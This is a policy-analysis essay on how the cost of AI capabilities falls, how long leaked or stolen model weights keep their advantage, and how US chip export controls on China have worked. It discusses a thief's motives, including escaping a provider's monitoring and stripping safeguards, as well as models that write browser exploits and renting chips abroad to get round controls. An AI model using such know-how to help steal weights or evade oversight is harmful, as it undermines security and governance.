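The cost of a fixed capability can be the cost of training a model that reaches a given score, of running it, or of the hardware minimum, the smallest machine that can hold such a model in memory. Someone with a leaked model file doesn't have to pay for training, so a fall in training cost mainly helps people who don't have the file.

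Getting a fixed capability becomes cheaper faster than running a fixed model does, because developers learn to fit the capability into smaller models. The invented model will always have 3 trillion parameters, so running it gets cheaper only as chips and the software for running models improve.

Better algorithms and training data reduce all three costs, while better chips reduce only the first two. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years, which is a 1.4-fold increase each year. Distillation into a smaller model reduces all three costs, but only after somebody has trained the larger one. Price competition reduces what customers pay to use a model, even if the seller's costs stay the same.

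### The formula

If a cost falls by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C₀ / k^t

where C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years and k is the yearly factor. The factors for different causes multiply. If better methods cut the arithmetic threefold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, k is 4.2. The table applies a low and a high value of k to the invented model's training run.

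| Years from now | Cost if k = 3 | Cost if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $114 million | $114 million |
| 1 | $38 million | $11.4 million |
| 2 | $12.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $4.2 million | $114,000 |
| 4 | $1.4 million | $11,400 |

If a capability initially costs C₀ and its cost falls by a factor of k each year, it will cost C after log(C₀/C) / log k years. A group with $1 million would have to wait 4.3 years at the low value of k and 2.1 years at the high one.

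Older cases give values near the low end. Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a k of about 3.8. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, so k was about 3.2.

### The price of running a model

Epoch AI tracked six tests over about three years, up to early 2025, and found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. But reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so their answers can be expensive even at a low price per token.

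Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got around this by pricing whole tests. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025, took the lowest price for each model, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. Then they fitted this equation:

log(price of the test) = constant + a × log-odds of the score + b × time

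The coefficient b gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since buyers who care about cost would choose from those. GPQA-Diamond tests science, AIME tests mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix problems in real software.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Fall for open-weight models only |
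|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The programming result is weak because it rests on 13 data points and its interval extends below a factor of 1, so the price may have stayed flat or risen.

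The last column is the best guide to what the holder of a copied model would pay, because any company can host an open-weight model, which keeps profit margins thin and prices close to the cost of the chips. Someone who runs a private copy on rented chips gains nothing when OpenAI accepts a smaller margin. Gundlach and colleagues divide the open-weight figures by the improvement in chips and attribute the remaining fall, roughly threefold a year, to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. Margins may not keep shrinking if demand for tokens continues to outgrow supply.

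No single k fits every level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. This may be because developers use distillation more for the stronger models.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December, though each token cost nearly three times as much. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is close to the estimate in *The Price of Progress*.

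*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives a much faster rate of decline, about 64-fold a year. On its test of unusual machine-learning tasks, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 cost about $0.60 per task, and a later open-weight model from Meta reached the same score for $0.0014.

At the other extreme, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, which are 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold falls per year. The models in each tier keep improving, so these figures understate how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper.

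### Estimates for training

Researchers who study training usually count operations instead of dollars, which leaves out improvements in chips. They call the yearly reduction algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better data. The best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues (2024), who analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for more recent models, most of which are higher.

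Researchers use two main methods to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. One is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and time. The other is to choose a score, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both methods, and requires at least three models for each line.

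| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first training stage only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, equation | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, lines | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Lines through models of 2023–2025, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| The same lines, weighted average | About 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

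*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the whole range from 3 to 60. The most disputed figure is 60, which critics said depended on a few inefficient models, above all xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had made up for weaker methods with a great deal of compute. When a more careful developer then reaches the same score with less compute, the saving looks like a huge advance in the field, although the better methods may already have existed.

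The objection is only partly right. Removing both models lowers the average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16. A more serious problem is that the lines for different scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how this happens. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year.

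A rate of 60 also leads to strange results if it lasts. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. If that cost fell 60-fold a year, training an equivalent model three years later would cost about $460, roughly a week's rent of a single H100, even without counting cheaper chips. The median of 16 is less sensitive to odd cases. Epoch AI's guess of 10 seems a reasonable middle value, but its range of 2 to 50 is more informative.

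Some of the measured saving comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. As with Minitron 4B, counting only the student's compute exaggerates the progress in methods. But the student's compute is the right thing to count when estimating how a capability spreads, because someone with a leaked or open-weight teacher doesn't have to train it.

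The savings may also be smaller for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small language model, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

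They found a likely explanation by training models of several sizes. The LSTM, an older architecture, needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much in runs of 3 × 10^16. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing at that rate, the switch to transformers accounts for most of the progress, and developers with large budgets got most of the benefit. That growth is far from certain, because the results for large models are extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments no larger than 10^18. The experiments also left out gains from better data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, put progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

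This matters for the formula because each fall in cost means a smaller training run. If the newer methods help less in smaller runs, k will shrink as costs fall, and the last rows of the worked example are too optimistic for the group that is waiting. Distillation has the opposite effect, since it helps small models most.

### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how good a model could run on the best gaming card available, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. Of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, Epoch AI set aside about 7 for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 for software. The remaining 23 or so can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, at just over half a byte per parameter. The invented model has 75 times as many parameters, so it would not fit.

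The best open-weight models that fit on such a card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of tests, a little over 7 months on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI had listed no newer measurement by the end of October 2026, so the lag for the current generation is unknown.

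The longer lag on LM Arena suggests that test scores overstate what small models can do. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, answered 31% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. Ten months later, Microsoft released Phi 3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters and scored 33%. But GPT-4 was still 74 points ahead on LM Arena, so people would prefer its answer about 60% of the time. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

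Long tasks widen the gap. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, and its cache then takes about 15 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Epoch AI also thinks there is probably a size below which distillation cannot produce a strong general agent.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That is plausible for answering difficult questions, but much less certain for work such as breaking into a network, where an agent has to keep track of a long series of steps. GLM-5.3, the model that wrote the Firefox exploits, has about 19 times as many parameters as the card can hold.

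### Who gains from falling costs

Falling costs help rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects that occur over time, adapting an idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance because it takes less money. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance.

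They illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, who all want a capability that none of them can afford yet. The numbers below are invented. The capability costs $1 billion to train today, and their budgets stay constant.

| Who | Budget | Wait if k = 3 | Wait if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $100 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| Medium-sized company | $1 million | 6.3 years | 3 years |
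| Individual | $10,000 | 10.5 years | 5 years |

The company reaches the capability log(100) / log k years after the developer, because its budget is 100 times smaller. The lag is 4.2 years at the low value of k and 2 years at the high value, however expensive the capability was at first. At the high value, by the time the company reaches the capability, the developer's $100 million buys what would cost $100 billion today. The developer has therefore moved on to something better, unless there is nothing better to reach.

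In practice, leading developers also raise their budgets. OpenAI's reported spending on a training run grew about 20-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The cost of running the best available model rises too, by 3- to 18-fold a year on the tests in *The Price of Progress*, because each new record takes a larger model or longer reasoning. Large developers keep some of their better methods secret, which slows everyone else. But the example assumes that people can use only models they train themselves, and a leak or an open-weight release removes the wait.

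The leading developer's advantage disappears on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer do noticeably better than a student. Some harmful uses may have a similar ceiling, because an attacker whose instructions already work gains little from better ones. Pilz and colleagues doubt that large developers can always use their stronger models for defense, since even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

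Some dangerous capabilities may never have required much compute. Pilz and colleagues discuss AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, because similar specialized tools could help someone design a biological weapon. They estimate that training it took 10^20 operations, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. The 32 H100s that can run one copy of the invented model would finish that training in a little over two hours.

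When a capability does take a lot of compute at first, a compute barrier delays access to it. Training the invented model on those 32 chips would take almost 150 years today. If better methods cut the required arithmetic threefold a year, then after about 4.6 years the same chips could train an equivalent model within a year. At tenfold a year, reaching that point would take 2.2 years. Barnett points out that a government with a legal limit on training compute would have to keep lowering it and keep watching smaller clusters, until a single consumer chip might be enough. Barnett also considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, since a government can take back chips but can't make researchers forget a better method.

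## How quickly leaked weights lose value

A leaked model file saves its holder from waiting until an equally good model becomes cheap to train or free to download. The leak matters more in a contest between companies or states if that wait would have been long. Several researchers have measured how long it takes for an equally good open-weight model to appear.

### Relative and absolute value

The absolute value of a model is what its holder can do with it, and its relative value is the advantage it gives over people who have other models. Suppose an army uses a model to plan its supply routes. Next year the model will plan as well as it does now, so its absolute value will be the same. But if the opposing army has a model that plans equally well by then, the first army's model will have lost its relative value.

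The absolute value of leaked weights can also fall, but only if something outside the model changes. For example, a model that finds flaws in a browser becomes less useful once the browser's developer has fixed them.

The head start measures how long the relative value lasts for a particular actor:

head start = date when the actor could have had an equal model anyway − date of the leak

Leaked weights give an actor an advantage only until they would have downloaded, bought access to or trained an equally good model anyway, whichever comes first. A rival developer whose own model is nearly as good gains perhaps a few weeks. A small company that depends on open-weight models gains however long those models take to catch up. Someone who can't get 32 H100s gains nothing, because they couldn't run the leaked model or an open-weight model of the same size.

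For an actor who would otherwise rely on open-weight models, the formula becomes

head start = lag − age of the model when it leaks

The lag here is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that equals it. If the lag is six months and the closed model leaks two months after its release, the leak makes weights of that quality available four months earlier than they would otherwise have been.

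### Estimates for the invented leak

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high. If Fable 5.1 had leaked on its release day, anyone able to run it would have had a head start of about two months. An organization that refuses to use Chinese models would have to wait longer for an open-weight equivalent. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and matched the level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

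Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its own capabilities index between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. Around the middle of 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

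The table applies these lags to the hypothetical model, assuming open-weight developers take as long to match it as they took to match earlier models.

| Basis of the estimate | Head start if the model leaks on its release day | If it leaks three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months | None |
| Epoch AI's index, average | 4 months | 1 month |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter definition | 6 months | 3 months |
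| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 5 to 7 months |

Private benchmarks are probably the best guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work, so a thief with demanding plans should expect a head start in the upper half of this range. The figures cover only closed models that open-weight models have already matched. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, and nobody yet knows how long that lead will last.

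### Why the measurements disagree

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind on December 3. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period. If a new open-weight model came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind the frontier, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114, or nearly four months. The average is a better guide than the lag at release to how long leaked weights keep their value, because one open-weight release can overtake several closed models at once, and the older ones have gone unmatched for longer than the newest.

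The measured lag also depends on how "equal" is defined. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times with randomly resampled test scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This threshold is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grows to six months if the best estimate of the open-weight model's score has to be higher than the closed model's.

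Epoch AI thinks the gap is larger on private benchmarks because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Part of the gap may be measurement error. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the score.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on some skills than on others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence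 because it has fewer tests of this type.

Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best one can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. The difference was larger in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of whether models could turn known flaws into complete exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

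Researchers disagree about the trend too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that open models' catch-up time has halved with each one. In the era of reasoning models, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of agents, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. But this trend rests on three points and depends on which model is used to mark the start of each era. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw a steady gap of about six months and thought a gap of six to nine months was most likely in future.

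A trend line for the gap between open and closed models falls steeply if it starts with DeepSeek V3, but is much flatter if it starts with R1, released a month later. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on its chart. Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind on a related index.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known leak of a language model was that of Meta's LLaMA in early 2023. Meta announced the models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that people could misuse the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

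Programmers soon ran the smaller versions of LLaMA on laptops, and researchers and hobbyists fine-tuned it into chatbots such as Vicuna. No major attack is publicly known to have depended on the leaked copy, but this is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, since a victim of fraud could hardly tell which model wrote the message.

Better models were soon free to download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Llama 2 to July 2023, less than five months after the leak, and this time Meta let anyone download the weights. In September the French company Mistral published a model with only 7 billion parameters that scores 111 on Epoch AI's index, close to the largest Llama 2's 113. By then, someone who had kept the leaked files secret would have had no reason to go on using them.

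But LLaMA was not a frontier model. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in the same month as the leak scores 126 on the index. Even Llama 2 scored far below GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, in Cloutier and colleagues' tests (39.9 against 75.7). The leak therefore gave criminals little that they could not already get from a paid service, except freedom from its monitoring. The head start was also short partly because Meta decided to publish LLaMA's successor, which a developer that sells access to its models would not plan to do.

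### What a thief wants the model for

The head start matters a great deal for some uses of a stolen model and hardly at all for others.

| Aim | Does the value decay? |
|---|---|
| Selling access, or selling the file | Yes, and it is mostly gone once an equal open-weight model appears |
| Gaining a military advantage | Yes, as the opponent's models improve |
| Monitoring a population | Hardly, because the people monitored have no competing model |
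| Learning the developer's methods | Yes, but only as others discover or publish them |
| Speeding up AI research | The advantage shrinks, but progress already made remains |
| Removing the safeguards to cause harm | Only if defenders adapt |

A thief who sells access to a stolen model has to compete on price once an equal model is free. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The seller might also get caught. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy.

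Selling leaked weights privately to another state is less conspicuous. Banerjee thinks a state might pay more than $100 million, unless open-weight models are close behind. The price should fall quickly. If a six-month head start is worth $100 million to a buyer, and each month is worth the same, the weights are worth $50 million three months later.

A thief can learn little from the weights about how the model was trained, unless the developer also trained it on internal documents. Banerjee suggests the thief could then ask the model about those documents. A thief who can take the weights can probably also take the code that runs the model and many of the training methods.

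Methods may well be worth more than weights, because they also help with the next model. Anthropic seems to think methods are worth protecting even when no weights are at stake. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

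### A stolen model that is not yet on sale

A thief who takes a model before its release gets a head start longer than the lag, because the model's age in the formula is negative. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate a gap of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

| Model stolen when training ends | With a lag of 4 months | With a lag of 10 months |
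|---|---|---|
| 114 days before release | 8 months | 14 months |
| 218 days before release | 11 months | 17 months |

These figures may still be too low for a model that its developer never releases. Lambert attributes much of the catching up to open-weight developers who distill the strongest closed models on the market, and outsiders can't distill a model they can't access. They would have to reach the same level on their own, and nobody would know when they had, because the unreleased model would have no public score to compare with.

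If the developer discovers the theft, it can shorten the thief's head start. Banerjee assumes that if the thief sold access to the stolen model, the developer would respond by releasing its own best model. That would destroy the thief's business, but it would also make a powerful model available sooner than planned, perhaps before the developer had finished safety testing.

### A frontier that speeds up

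AI now does part of the research that improves AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up near 1.3-fold or 3-fold. Across models from all developers, METR measured a speed-up of only 1.4-fold.

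The faster frontier models improve, the sooner a stolen model becomes outdated. If the pace doubles, a model stolen four months ago trails the newest one by what used to be eight months of progress. But the thief's head start over people who use open-weight models depends on how fast open-weight models improve.

Suppose open-weight developers are four months behind when the frontier doubles its pace, and a thief steals the newest model a year later. If these developers doubled their pace at the same time as the frontier, they match the stolen model two months after the theft. If they continue at the old pace, they take 16 months. In the year before the theft, the frontier made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace while they made 12, which added 12 months to their original four-month gap.

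So far the followers seem to have kept up. AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap had broadly held.

A thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own research. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, so AI alone would make research about 1.8 times as fast. At that rate, a thief with a four-month head start would do 7.2 months' worth of research in those four months, a gain of 3.2 months. With Banerjee's hypothetical model, which speeds up research fivefold, it would do 20 months' worth and gain 16. The thief would keep this gain even after everyone else had an equal model and sped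 up as well.

Most thieves would probably gain less than 3.2 months, because Anthropic's pace also depends on its chips and on people who know how to work with the model. A thief with far fewer chips can't test as many ideas. Meanwhile, the original developer is using the same model or a better one. A country a year behind would therefore lose ground more slowly, but a 1.8-fold speed-up would not take it past the leader. A fivefold speed-up might, if the country had enough chips and the leader was slow to use the model itself.

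### Capabilities that stay dangerous

Some capabilities are dangerous once a model reaches a certain level, however good other models are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier but still wrote working exploits for six versions of Firefox.

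When a model with such a capability leaks, the head start is also the time that defenders lose. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If the hypothetical model leaks to everyone on its release day, that time drops from six or seven months to zero.

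Defenders can reduce the absolute value of a hacking model, but this takes a lot of work. So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) takes reports of overstretched security staff as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. Lambert expects the number of newly found flaws to level off, but only after a long time. A leaked model would then find fewer weaknesses, at least in software whose owners install the updates.

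Biological weapons are harder to defend against, since people can't be sent an update that makes them immune to a new pathogen. If open-weight models will have the same knowledge within a year, a leak brings the danger forward by at most a year. But open-weight developers may deliberately leave out dangerous knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the model's training data. The model still kept a good deal of skill, matching a closed model from June in AISI's simulated networks. If developers learn to remove such skills more completely, a stolen model that still has them could keep its advantage in that field for years, long after open-weight models have overtaken it in everything else.

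## How chip export controls on China have worked

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so how long a leaked model stays ahead of openly available ones depends largely on how fast those companies can improve theirs. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow them by withholding the best AI chips. These export controls are the largest real test of a hardware chokepoint so far. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, but a good part of what they have comes from chips that the controls were meant to keep from them.

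### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It restricted sales to China of chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower links. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 2,048 of these, called H800s. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted these chips too, by basing the limit mainly on processing power. It also applied the new limits to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

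The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It would have given close allies unlimited access to chips and set national quotas for more than 120 other countries, while China and other embargoed states remained barred. It also introduced controls on some model weights. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

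In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse any application to sell China a chip as good as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case, provided the seller meets certain conditions. The number of chips sold to China must not exceed half the number of the same chips sold in the United States, and the sales must not make American customers wait longer. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before the chips leave the country.

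The new policy covers only customers inside China and Macau, so a Chinese company that might get a license for chips in Shanghai still faces a presumption of refusal for the same chips at its data center in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad, because the export-control office did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an export. It reached that conclusion in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider, Datasection.

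The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, tries to end Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows the data center will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

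"A lot" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A data center therefore reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s, which draw roughly a megawatt, or with about 300 of the newer GB200s. INF Tech's contract was roughly seven times the threshold and Tencent's nearly 50 times.

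The table shows what a Chinese company could do with 760 rented H100s. It uses the earlier assumptions about the invented model and DeepSeek's own figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for V3.

| Job | Result with 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| Train the invented model | More than 6 years |
| Train DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months |
| Run the invented model | 23 copies |

The threshold is low enough to prevent a company from training a frontier model but high enough to let it run one. A Chinese company with the leaked file could rent all the chips it needed to serve a modest number of users without anyone applying for a license. A fixed threshold will also become less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, then in about 20 months the same 760 chips could train a model as good as the hypothetical one in a year or less.

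A company cannot avoid the rule simply by dividing a large training run among several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centers, meaning those whose network connections let them share work and operate as one. Ten sites that each ran their own copies of a model for different users would probably not count as linked, so the rule again restricts training more than inference.

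The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center owner bought chips to serve Japanese customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner needs a license. Owners who were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have until February 17, 2027, to get one, or they may face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so owners may challenge them.

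Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because the government does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also run a language model, and an inspector who only counted the chips could not tell how they were being used.

The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that somebody will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The government may add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

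A third part of the rule requires chip factories to presume that any advanced processor they make for a customer is a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence that it is not. The rule gives designers from certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from TSMC through a front company.

Officials will still consider applications from data centers with Chinese customers case by case, so these restrictions are not a complete ban. But the first effects were large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion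 of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These reactions came in the first two weeks, before the office had decided many applications, and some of the business may come back.

### Why the control on model weights disappeared

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models had been exempt. The repeal removed the entry for weights from the control list and deleted the term's legal definition (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). It also removed a warning to cloud companies that help foreign customers train models covered by the requirement (Bureau of Industry and Security, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*).

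In May 2025 the government justified rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule by saying that it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). These objections apply to the whole rule, above all to the quotas for friendly countries, and are not an admission that nobody can control a file. The November text adds only that nobody ever enforced the rule. Gayed mocks the idea of policing "mathematical weights", but that is the opinion of an investment newsletter.

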